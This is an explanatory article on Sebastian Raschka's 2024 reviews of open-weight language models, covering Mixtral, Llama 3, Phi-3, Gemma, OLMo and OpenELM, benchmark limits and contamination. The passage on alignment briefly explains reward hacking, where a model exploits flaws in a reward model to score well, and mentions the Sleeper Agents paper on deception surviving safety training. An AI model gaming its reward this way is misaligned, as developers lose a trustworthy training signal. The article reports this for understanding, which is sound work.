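# Sebastian Raschka's 2024 Reviews of Open-Weight Language Models

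## The articles and the background they assume

Sebastian Raschka is a machine-learning researcher and educator who writes *Ahead of AI*, a newsletter about research on large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries or computer code. In 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and others released many such models with open weights, meaning anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own hardware. Raschka reviewed these releases as they appeared, for readers who wanted to know how the models worked and which were worth using.

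Raschka came to the subject from statistics. After a PhD at Michigan State University, he was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison until 2023. By the time of the reviews, he was a staff research engineer at Lightning AI, a New York startup that makes software for training neural networks. In a March 2024 interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Open-Source LLM Libraries and Techniques, with Dr. Sebastian Raschka* (2024), he said he worked at the intersection of open-source software and language-model research. His work included helping to develop LitGPT, a library of language-model code. He was also about halfway through writing a book, *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, which went on sale that November.

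Both projects influenced the reviews. Raschka approaches a new model as someone who may have to rebuild it, so he pays close attention to vocabulary sizes and the placement of normalization layers. He worked for none of the companies whose models he reviewed, and he wrote the newsletter in his free time.

### The articles in order

*Blog and Notes* (Raschka, 2026) gives exact dates for most of the articles on Raschka's website. His monthly reviews usually appeared around the end of the month they covered or some days into the next.

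- Around the start of February 2024: *Model Merging, Mixtures of Experts, and Towards Smaller LLMs*, the review of January. It covers Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and the much smaller TinyLlama. (His website's list omits this article. It includes papers up to 31 January, and it came out before another article of 18 February.)
- 3 March 2024: *Research Papers in February 2024*, on OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma.
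- 31 March 2024: *Tips for LLM Pretraining and Evaluating Reward Models*. Several large models came out that month, but Raschka found too little detailed information about them and wrote about research papers instead, including one on the reward models behind preference tuning.
- 12 May 2024: *How Good Are the Latest Open LLMs? And Is DPO Better Than PPO?*, the review of April. The models are Mixtral 8x22B, Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Apple's OpenELM.
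- 17 August 2024: *New LLM Pre-training and Post-training Paradigms*, on Alibaba's Qwen 2, Apple's foundation models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Apple described how it trained its models but did not release the weights.
- Around New Year 2025 and later that January: *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part One)* and *Part Two*, which pick one paper for each month of the year. A combined version on his website bears the date 23 January 2025.

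Raschka has corrected some of the articles since subscribers first read them. In a comment on the January review, a reader pointed out that his arithmetic gave a 7-billion-parameter model 9 billion parameters outside one type of layer, which is impossible. The article now contains the reader's version of the sum. Another reader objected to a claim that TinyLlama's long training contradicted the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. Training a model for longer than the rule recommends can still improve it but is not the best use of the budget, and Raschka reworded the article to reflect this. The corrections make the articles more reliable as reference material but slightly less reliable as a record of what he thought in the month of a release.

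### From raw text to an assistant

The reviews assume that the reader knows how developers make a chatbot. In a June talk, *Understanding the LLM Development Cycle*, Raschka (2024) explained the process from the beginning, with examples that are useful here.

The first and by far the largest stage is pre-training. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. Raschka's sample begins "In the heart of the city stood the old library", so the model should predict "the" after "In" and "heart" after "In the". At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,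 \dots, x_{t-1})$. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion parameters.

Training a model to predict the next token requires no manual labeling, because the correct answer is already in the text, so developers can train on trillions of tokens. The finished model also writes by predicting the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text, so "This" becomes "This is" and then "This is an".

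A model at this stage, usually called a base model, continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, because a question in its training data may be followed by another question. The developers therefore use supervised finetuning (SFT), training it on instructions paired with good answers. In one of Raschka's examples, the instruction asks for a sentence in the passive voice, the input is "The team achieved great results" and the answer is "Great results were achieved by the team." A template joins the instruction, input and answer into one text, and the model learns from it by predicting tokens, much as it did in pre-training. Finetuning uses far less data. Alibaba's team pre-trained most sizes of Qwen 2 on 7 trillion tokens, then finetuned on 500,000 examples, which the model went through twice.

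Preference tuning comes last. Raschka illustrates it with two answers to a question about what to look for in a new laptop. One discusses processor speed, memory and storage type. The other advises a frequent traveller to choose something light, with a comfortable keyboard and a battery that lasts all day. Neither is wrong, so there is no single correct text to imitate. A judge picks the better answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers of the preferred kind. The judge used to be a person, but Raschka said on the Super Data Science Podcast that researchers had begun to use GPT-4 instead.

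Developers can use such judgements in training in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to score answers and then train the assistant to earn high scores, traditionally with an algorithm called PPO. The newer method, DPO, trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. In his August article, Raschka uses "post-training" to cover both supervised finetuning and preference tuning.

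Raschka ended his talk with some rules of thumb that explain much of the interest in open weights. He told the audience that pre-training from scratch is "expensive, almost never necessary". Someone who downloads a base model avoids that expense and can go straight to finetuning it for their own purpose.

### What an MMLU score measures

The reviews most often compare models by their scores on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test published in 2020. Raschka's sample question asks who speaks the line that begins "To be, or not to be", with Macbeth, Othello, Hamlet and King Lear as the options. The actual test covers many academic and professional subjects, from law to computer science. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

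MMLU is cheap to run, fairly objective and covers many subjects. But a model can pick Hamlet from a list of four without being able to write a readable paragraph about the play. The score also doesn't measure whether the model follows complicated instructions, keeps track of a long conversation or replies "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts MMLU among the benchmarks that track general progress over time rather than a model's fitness for any one task. The scoring method also matters a little. The simplified code on Raschka's slide looks for an exact match, so a model that replied "Hamlet" without the letter C would get no credit.

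Another problem is contamination. If the test questions were in the training text, the model may have memorized the answers, and outsiders cannot check this when the developer keeps the training data private. In his February review, Raschka suspected that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had done well on one summarization dataset partly because they had already trained on it, but added that nobody could tell without knowing the training data. In August he singled out Apple for praise because its researchers had removed benchmark material from their training data.

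Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are one of four common ways to evaluate a language model that Raschka lists in an October 2025 overview. Verifiers check answers automatically, for instance in mathematics. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by the votes of users who compare two responses. A strong model can also judge the answers, as GPT-4 does in AlpacaEval. At the end of his August 2024 article, Raschka noted that several of the models he had just discussed were missing from both Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, which left multiple-choice scores as the only direct comparison. He had warned near the start of the article that MMLU "has its limitations", but he used it because developers reported it and there was little else to use.

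### Open weights and full openness

Developers who let people download a model don't always disclose how they made it. OLMo is the clearest case of a fully open model in the reviews. Its developers released the weights, the training data, the training and evaluation code and the log files. Google released Gemma's weights and a technical report. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B under a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but disclosed nothing about the training data. Raschka called this omission a "small nitpick" and guessed that the company wanted to avoid arguments about copyright.

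Nathan Lambert made a sharper distinction in his newsletter Interconnects when OLMo came out. He argued that the public perceived Llama 2 and Mistral's models as open although they fell short of the standard, and that no leading language model had been fully transparent for years, perhaps since before GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert had worked on OLMo and so had a stake in the comparison, but the list of what each developer released supports it.

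Raschka's own vocabulary is looser than this. In the January review he calls TinyLlama "fully open source", by which he means that the training code and the saved models are available. In February he uses "completely open source" to cover OLMo's dataset and logs as well, but a few paragraphs later he also counts Llama 2 and Mistral among "open-source models". Readers therefore have to check what was released in each case. They also have to check the licence separately. According to Raschka, Meta's licence did not allow people to use a Llama model's output to improve other models until Llama 3.1.

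With the weights and the code that runs them, anyone can inspect a model's design and test how it behaves. Outsiders have to trust claims about the training data and explanations of why the model turned out well, unless the data is public or the developers ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Raschka complained in August that "details about the dataset are scarce". A year later he told a reader that comparing training data was still tricky because developers did not fully disclose it.

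### How Raschka worked

Raschka started from what the developers had published, which might be a long technical report or just a blog post. He also read the code when there was any. For Llama 3, he put LitGPT's configuration files for the old and new models side by side to show the changes in design. He and his colleagues also added Gemma to LitGPT, which let him check a puzzling sentence in Google's report against Google's code. Apple's paper on OpenELM didn't explain the choice of training data, so he asked about it, and one of the paper's authors answered.

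Raschka also rewrote models from scratch. In the second part of his review of the year, he recommends building the Llama architecture oneself and then loading Meta's published weights as a "sanity check". If the rebuilt design is wrong, the weights will not fit, or the model will produce nonsense. This gave Raschka good first-hand evidence about architecture, but it does not show whether the developer's benchmark scores are right or where a model's abilities came from.

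Raschka mostly repeated the developers' own performance figures. In the April review he took a chart from Mistral AI's announcement and added the MMLU scores from Meta's announcement of Llama 3. The combined chart is handy, but small differences in how each company ran the test could move the points. In February he could not tell whether Google's figures for Gemma belonged to the base model or the finetuned one, and assumed the latter. He reported no benchmark runs of his own in the reviews. He knew how to do them, since his June talk pointed the audience to a standard evaluation program and to LitGPT's instructions for using it, so the likelier reasons are time and cost. He occasionally passed on what other users had told him, such as their doubts about Phi-3, and presented these remarks as hearsay.

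### What "alignment" means in these articles

When Raschka writes that a developer "aligned" a model, he means that the model went through preference tuning, which is a training step. In AI safety, "alignment" often refers to the much larger problem of making sure that AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue the goals that people intend. In the April review, Raschka says the purpose of the training step is to improve the "safety and helpfulness" of the responses. In the March review, he writes "helpfulness and harmlessness" instead, and claims only that reward modelling helps with safety "to some extent".

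When Raschka asks whether DPO or PPO is better for alignment, he is asking which algorithm gets more out of a set of preference judgements. He does not argue in these articles about catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate open-weight models. His December bookmark list in *LLM Research Papers* (Raschka, 2024) includes *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about deceptive behaviour that survives safety training, but lists only its title, among hundreds of others.

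The two senses of the word come closest in the January review, where Raschka explains reward hacking. A model in RLHF may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model to get high scores without doing what its developers wanted. Many safety researchers see this as a small version of the larger problem, while Raschka treats it as an engineering fault that might be fixed. The paper under review proposed averaging the weights of several reward models. A model trained with an average of ten reward models beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

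## Reported scores and training data: Mixtral, Llama 3 and Phi-3

In his April review, Raschka uses each release's heading to state a lesson. The heading for Mixtral 8x22B is "Larger models are better!", the one for Llama 3 is "Larger data is better!" and the one for Phi-3 is "Higher-quality data is better!" All three releases came with blog posts or short technical papers, so Raschka had little information beyond the benchmark scores and amounts of training data that the developers reported.

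Raschka's main evidence is a chart he adapted from Mistral AI, which plots MMLU scores against active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token. Their number determines how much computation each token takes. Llama 3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so the points Raschka added for it belong at 8 and 70 billion. Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its position on the chart understates how much memory the model needs. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Mistral AI note in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), their paper on the earlier Mixtral 8x7B, that memory use depends on all 47 billion parameters, not just the 13 billion active ones.

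Combining scores from different companies is risky, but MMLU was a fairly safe choice. Mistral AI measured 70.6% for Mixtral 8x7B, and Microsoft got 70.5% when it tested the model for its *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the two companies got 84.4% and 70.4%, so a combined chart of HellaSwag scores would have been close to meaningless.

The bigger problem with the lessons is that Llama 3 and Phi-3 differ in size, quantity of data, type of data, vocabulary and post-training, so their scores cannot show which difference mattered. Raschka acknowledged this difficulty in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025), which opens by calling such comparisons "notoriously challenging". Llama 2 offers better evidence than Mixtral 8x22B that "larger models are better", because Meta trained every size on the same data. In Mistral AI's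 tests, the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 44.4%, 55.6% and 69.9% on MMLU.

### Mixtral and the mixture-of-experts forecast

The April article refers readers to the January review of Mixtral 8x7B, which works the same way, for an explanation of Mixtral's design. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. In each of Mixtral 8x7B's 32 layers, eight parallel feed-forward modules, called experts, replace the usual one.

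A small router chooses two experts for each token. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix $W_g$ to get eight scores, keeps the two highest and converts them into weights that add up to one. The other six experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. In the example Raschka (2024) gives, the weights are [0, 0, 0.63, 0, 0, 0.37, 0, 0], so the third expert contributes 63% of the result and the sixth 37%. The router makes a new choice at every layer and for every token.

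Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's experts, despite the name, showed almost no specialisation in topics such as biology or philosophy. The patterns they did find had more to do with the form of the text. For instance, indentation in computer code tended to go to the same experts. In the middle of the network, neighbouring tokens shared a first-choice expert about a quarter of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

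The name "8x7B" is also misleading, because the model does not have 56 billion parameters. Only the feed-forward modules come in eight copies, and the experts share everything else. Raschka works out the sizes from two published totals. Let $F$ be the parameters of one expert, added up over all the layers, and $S$ the shared parameters, both in billions. Mixtral has eight experts and the dense Mistral 7B has the equivalent of one:

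$$S + 8F = 47, \qquad S + F = 7.$$

Subtracting gives $7F = 40$, so $F \approx 5.71$ and $S \approx 1.29$. Two experts plus the shared part come to $1.29 + 2 \times 5.71 \approx 12.7$, which rounds to the advertised 13 billion active parameters. By the dimensions in Mistral AI's paper, each expert has three 4,096 by 14,336 matrices in each of 32 layers, or about 5.64 billion parameters. The shared part has about 1.6 billion, slightly more than Raschka's estimate, mainly because "7B" is rounded down from about 7.2 billion.

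Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on MMLU with less than a fifth of the active parameters. It beat Llama 2 13B, which needs about the same computation per token, by 15 points. But Mistral AI's dense 7B model scored 62.5%, already 7 points above Llama 2 13B, so nearly half of Mixtral's lead probably doesn't come from the mixture-of-experts design. Mistral AI's undisclosed training data may account for some of the rest.

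In January, Raschka wished for a fairer test that compared Mixtral with dense Mistral models of 47 and 56 billion parameters and with a Llama 2 70B trained on the same data. The comparison with a dense 47B model would show how much quality Mixtral loses by using only two experts at a time. He admitted that the study would be very expensive.

Raschka also predicted that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models would be a main focus of most open-source projects in 2024. At the end of the year, he wrote that open MoE models had been less popular than he expected. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 were all dense. He then added a note to the same article because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese MoE model, had come out in December. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, or 5.5%, compared with 28% for Mixtral. In each MoE layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one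 additional expert processes every token.

By the end of 2025, open-weight models had "more or less converged" on MoE layers, according to *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025). Mistral AI had adopted DeepSeek-V3's architecture for its new flagship. In early 2026, Raschka was still describing new releases, including Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, by their resemblance to DeepSeek in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

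The forecast was right about the direction, but the change came about a year later than predicted. The forecast also fits large models much better than small ones. In the architecture comparison, Raschka explains that dense models are easier to finetune and deploy, while MoE models are cheaper to serve at scale. People who download a model to run or adapt it themselves mostly choose small ones. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how people use open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. In May 2026 the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were all dense.

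### Llama 3 and the value of more data

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. The architecture hardly changed, apart from a larger vocabulary and the addition of grouped-query attention, a memory-saving technique, to the smaller version. In April Raschka therefore named the larger dataset as the main reason for the improvement. Ruling out the architecture doesn't rule out better training methods, though, and in his review of the year Raschka himself stressed how much more sophisticated Meta's pre-training and post-training had become since Llama 2.

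Meta's account of the training runs is better evidence because the model stays fixed while the amount of data grows. Meta reported that both the 8B and the 70B model were still improving log-linearly at 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the data produced roughly the same gain. Raschka concluded that training on even more data would help further.

Going from 2 to 15 trillion tokens multiplies the training data by 7.5. If the trend continued, another gain of the same size would require multiplying it by 7.5 again, to about 112 trillion tokens. In early 2025 Raschka agreed that scaling up data was bringing diminishing returns and expected progress from it to level off. This changes the emphasis of what he wrote in April 2024 but does not contradict it.

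Llama 3 was also trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. For an 8B model, that rule gives 160 billion tokens, though Meta's announcement put the figure at about 200 billion. The 8B model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, more than 90 times the rule's ratio.

Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. For Llama 3 8B the product is $8 \times 10^9 \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 1.2 \times 10^{23}$. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with $N$ parameters, where $20N^2 = 1.2 \times 10^{23}$. That gives about 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, which is close to Llama 2 70B. The two models took about the same compute to train. Llama 2 70B scores a few points higher on MMLU, but Llama 3 8B needs only about a ninth of the computation for each token it generates.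 The lower score can be worth accepting if a developer expects many people to run the model.

In his review of the year, Raschka discussed another drawback of training on more data. People who run models on laptops or phones often quantize them, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. He chose *Scaling Laws for Precision*, a November 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, as one of his papers of the year because it shows that models trained on more data lose more quality when quantized. At three bits, a very low precision, additional pre-training data can even make the quantized model worse. Raschka wrote that the finding called for rethinking the "more data is better" mindset. He had used a similar phrase as a heading in April.

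### Phi-3 and the trouble with good scores

Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama 3 8B. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of synthetic text and of web pages heavily filtered for educational value. For example, a Premier League football result may be worth including for a very large model, but Microsoft's researchers would remove it to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. In a second phase, they trained the model on the most strictly filtered pages, along with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills.

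Microsoft tested all the models in its comparison with the same internal software. Phi-3-mini scored 68.8% on MMLU and averaged 69.7% over 20 benchmarks, while the finetuned Llama 3 8B scored 66.5% and averaged 67.3%. Llama 3 was ahead on six of the 20, including medical exam questions, computer programming and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Phi-3-mini "simply does not have the capacity" to store many facts. Microsoft suggested connecting it to a search engine.

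Raschka summed up Phi-3's "secret sauce" as quality over quantity, but Phi-3-mini also had a lot of training data for its size. It was trained on about 870 tokens per parameter, over 40 times the Chinchilla figure and three times the Llama 2 7B figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 44.4% |
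| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 69.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 66.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 868 | 68.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 343 | 78.0% |

(Mistral AI measured the Llama 2 scores and Microsoft the others.)

By the same multiplication as before, training Phi-3-mini still took only about a tenth of the computation of training Llama 3 8B. This estimate leaves out the computation for the model that wrote the synthetic text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, so part of what Raschka calls data quality came from a stronger model.

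Tests of FineWeb, a public dataset that Raschka chose as his June highlight, are much better evidence that data quality matters than Phi-3's scores are, because only the filter changed. Penedo and colleagues tested their filtering rules one by one. For each rule, they trained two small models of the same design, one on 360 billion tokens filtered with the rule and one on 360 billion tokens filtered without it, and compared the benchmark scores.

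Raschka also had reason to doubt those scores. In April he reported that many people he had talked to found Phi-3 much worse than Llama 3 for anything other than benchmarks. Within weeks, it became possible to test part of this suspicion.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for overfitting to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. A model overfits a benchmark when it does better on its questions than on equally hard new ones. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set of 1,205 problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They also checked that the two sets were alike. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely above chance, and people given a time limit solved slightly more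 of the new problems than of the old.

Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Accuracy fell 6% for Phi-2, the predecessor of Phi-3. A drop of that size would roughly cancel Phi-3-mini's lead over Llama 3 8B on GSM8k (82.5% against 77.4%), but would still leave it far above Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 64.7% in Microsoft's tests. Although Phi-2's scores were inflated, it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times its size.

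Memorized test questions probably caused only part of the overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation between how much a model overfitted and the probability it assigned to the text of the GSM8k questions. One exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base version assigned the questions the lowest probability of any model and whose finetuned version assigned them the highest, though the two overfitted to a similar degree. Developers can also cause overfitting by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it, and the usual check for copied test questions would detect neither practice.

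Raschka returned to the suspicion when Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% on MMLU, up from 77.9% for the Phi-3 model of the same size. But its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had published that October, was 3.0, down from 7.6 for Phi-3. Raschka suggested, as "just my hypothesis", that Phi-4 might be overfitting to the older benchmarks, which would explain a poor result on one it had not been trained on.

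A lack of factual knowledge fits Phi-4's low SimpleQA score better than overfitting does. SimpleQA was just as new to Phi-3, which did better. Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school mathematics competitions held after Abdin and colleagues had finished collecting its training data. That is good evidence against overfitting in mathematics, though not in other subjects. Most of Phi-4's training data is synthetic text, and Raschka notes in the same article that models trained only on synthetic text did badly on knowledge benchmarks. Phi-4 may also have declined to answer more often, which would lower its score without meaning that it knew less.

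The same weakness may explain some of the complaints about Phi-3, since people ask chatbots for facts as well as for reasoning. Poor instruction-following may be another reason. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the 14B Phi-3 scored 57.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size, released some months later, scored 78.7%. Judging by downloads, Phi never became as popular as its benchmark scores might have predicted. No Phi model appears in any of the top-ten lists that Lambert and Brand compiled for seven size classes in May 2026.

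### Llama's popularity

In January 2025 Raschka wrote that he believed Llama would "remain the go-to model for most users", much as ChatGPT had stayed ahead of good competitors. He credited the brand, solid all-round performance and the ease of finetuning. He also said that his view of Llama's popularity was a personal impression and that he had no source to cite.

The impression was accurate for that month. Llama's share of the open-model text generated through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. Lambert and Brand also date Llama's largest lead in downloads to the first quarter of that year. By August its recorded share on OpenRouter was zero, though the data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so a few people may still have been using it. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had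 942 million to Llama's 476 million. The shift was even larger among new models built on top of existing ones, where Llama's share fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69%.

Raschka wrote in his 2025 architecture comparison that Qwen3 0.6B had replaced the 1B Llama 3 for most of his purposes. At the end of that year, he wrote that Llama "fell almost completely out of favor" with the open-weight community, and listed this among the developments he would not have expected.

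Llama 4, which Raschka had looked forward to, came out in April 2025 and became his main example of "benchmaxxing", the pursuit of benchmark scores for their own sake. It scored extremely well on established tests but disappointed users. He now treats a benchmark as a minimum requirement. A low score shows that a model is bad, but if two models both meet the requirement, the one with the higher score is not necessarily better. This view is much more cautious than his April 2024 chart.

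Older Llama models have kept their popularity better than the Llama brand has. In May 2026 the finetuned Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model in its size class, with 152 million downloads to 134 million for its closest Qwen rival, and Llama 3.1 70B also led its class. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, and automated systems inflate them by fetching the same files repeatedly. Even so, Raschka's forecast for Llama as a whole has held up less well than his April 2024 recommendation of Llama 3 8B, which he called perhaps the most interesting all-rounder for finetuning because it fits comfortably on a single graphics processor.

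## Code and training reports: Gemma, OpenELM and the summer releases

For Gemma, OLMo, OpenELM and the four model families in his August article, Raschka could draw on published code, a detailed paper or a long training report as well as benchmark scores.

### Gemma

Google released Gemma in February 2024 in two sizes, 2B and 7B. Raschka wrote that it outperformed Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B "by a large margin". The margin over Llama 2 was large, but the margin over Mistral was much smaller. In Google's technical report, *Gemma* (2024), Gemma 7B averages 56.9% over 18 benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for Llama 2 7B and 54.5% for Mistral 7B.

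Google did not explain the scores, so Raschka offered two reasons and labelled them as assumptions. Gemma has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times the size of Llama 2's, and Google trained the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The amount of data is the more plausible reason, because Google took the vocabulary from its multilingual Gemini models, while Gemma learned mostly from English text. Google also raised the share of high-quality data towards the end of training, which may have helped.

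Gemma 7B is also larger than its name suggests, as Raschka pointed out. A language model keeps a vector for every token in its vocabulary, in a table known as the embedding matrix. Gemma 7B's table has 256,128 rows of 3,072 numbers, or about 0.79 billion parameters. The model needs a matrix of this shape twice: at the start to turn tokens into vectors, and at the end to turn the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Gemma uses the same matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying. The other parameters come to 7.75 billion, so the total is

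$$7.75 + 0.79 \approx 8.5 \text{ billion}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 7.75 + 2 \times 0.79 \approx 9.3 \text{ billion}$$

if the shared matrix counts twice. Raschka gave both totals, but 8.5 billion is the number of parameters the model actually stores. Llama 2 7B has about 6.7 billion, so Gemma was more than a quarter larger than the model it beat so easily. In his 2025 architecture comparison, Raschka noted that leaving embedding parameters out of a model's advertised size had become common practice across the field.

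Raschka's guess that Google's scores belonged to the finetuned model was probably wrong. In its *Gemma 2* report (2024), Google repeats nine of the first Gemma 7B's 18 scores unchanged under the heading "Pre-training Evaluations".

The code was most useful where Google's report was misleading. A transformer repeatedly rescales each token's vector so that its numbers stay in a manageable range. Gemma does this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. In the first version of its report, Google wrote that it normalized both the input and the output of every attention and feed-forward module, and presented this as a departure from standard practice. For a module $f$ and an input $x$, that would mean computing

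$$x + \mathrm{norm}(f(\mathrm{norm}(x))).$$

Raschka looked at Google's code and found that Gemma normalizes only the input of each sub-layer, $x + f(\mathrm{norm}(x))$, as Llama 2 does. A later version of the *Gemma* paper also describes normalizing only the input. Google did normalize both the input and the output in Gemma 2.

Andrei Aksionov, who worked on adding Gemma to LitGPT, found two more details that the report omits. Gemma adds 1 to each learned scale in its normalization layers, and it multiplies the token vectors by the square root of their dimension, about 55, before the first layer. Raschka could not tell how much these choices mattered for quality, but Google's weights will not work properly in code that leaves them out.

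The code could not settle whether a design choice was a good one. Gemma's feed-forward modules use GeGLU where Llama 2 uses SwiGLU. Both multiply the input by two matrices, apply a smooth function $\phi$ to one of the results and multiply the two together entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{output} = W_3\,(\phi(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x).$$

GeGLU and SwiGLU differ only in $\phi$, which is GELU in GeGLU and Swish in SwiGLU. Raschka complained that no ablation showed which was better, and suspected that Google may have wanted to make Gemma slightly more different from Llama 2. He had no evidence for this motive. Google says it modelled Gemma on Gemini, so it may have kept what its engineers were used to. For Gemma 2, Google published small ablations of the attention design, the depth of the network and the attention window, but again none of GeGLU.

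### OLMo and full disclosure

OLMo, released the same month, gave outsiders much more to investigate. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that included Dolma, a dataset of about 2.7 trillion tokens, and hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can also reconstruct which texts went into each training batch, so a researcher could take a half-trained OLMo, look up the texts it was trained on next and measure what it learned.

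Raschka valued the lists of settings for his own experiments but wished the paper had "more insights and analyses". For example, OLMo's normalization layers have no learned scales. Groeneveld and colleagues write that this was the fastest option they considered and, they believed, the safest, but they do not show how it affected the model's scores. Raschka noted the lack of ablations here too, and added that the public log files would let others do some of the analysis.

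OLMo 7B performed about as well as its rivals, averaging 69.3% on eight tasks, compared with 70.5% for Llama 2 7B. Its successors have not topped the leaderboards either, but Raschka called the OLMo models "a great blueprint for developing LLMs" in his architecture comparison.

### OpenELM and layer-wise scaling

Raschka's favourite release in April was OpenELM, which he preferred to Llama 3. OpenELM is a set of small models from Apple with 270 million, 450 million, 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Apple published the training code, logs and checkpoints and used only public datasets.

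Most transformers give every layer the same dimensions. OpenELM's layers are narrow near the input and become wider towards the output, an approach called layer-wise scaling. Two things grow. One is the number of attention heads, the parallel units that each combine information from earlier tokens in their own way. The other is the width of the feed-forward module. Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues (2024), in *OpenELM*, number the $N$ layers from 0 and calculate two multipliers for layer $i$:

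$$\alpha_i = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\,i}{N-1}, \qquad \beta_i = \beta_{\min} + \frac{(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,i}{N-1}.$$

Layer $i$ has $\alpha_i d / d_h$ heads and a feed-forward width of $\beta_i d$, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector and $d_h$ is how many of those numbers each head handles. The 1.1B model has 28 layers, with $d = 2{,}048$ and $d_h = 64$. Across those layers, $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and $\beta$ from 0.5 to 4.

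- The first layer has $0.5 \times 2{,}048 / 64 = 16$ heads and a feed-forward width of 1,024.
- The tenth layer, a third of the way up, has $\alpha \approx 0.67$ and $\beta \approx 1.67$, which gives about 21 heads and a width of about 3,400.
- The last layer has 32 heads and a width of 8,192.

Mehta and colleagues credit this allocation with better accuracy. Their 1.1B model beat the slightly larger OLMo 1B by 1.3, 2.4 and 1.7 points on three overlapping sets of benchmarks. Both models scored about 27% or less on MMLU, barely above guessing, so the lead comes from other tests, mostly of common sense.

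Raschka reported that OpenELM had done this with half of OLMo's training data. Mehta and colleagues list 1.5 trillion tokens for OpenELM and 3 trillion for OLMo 1B, but Groeneveld and colleagues give 2 trillion for OLMo 1B in their own paper. They say they trained some models for part of a second pass over the same data, which might explain the difference. OpenELM used less data by either count, though perhaps only a quarter less.

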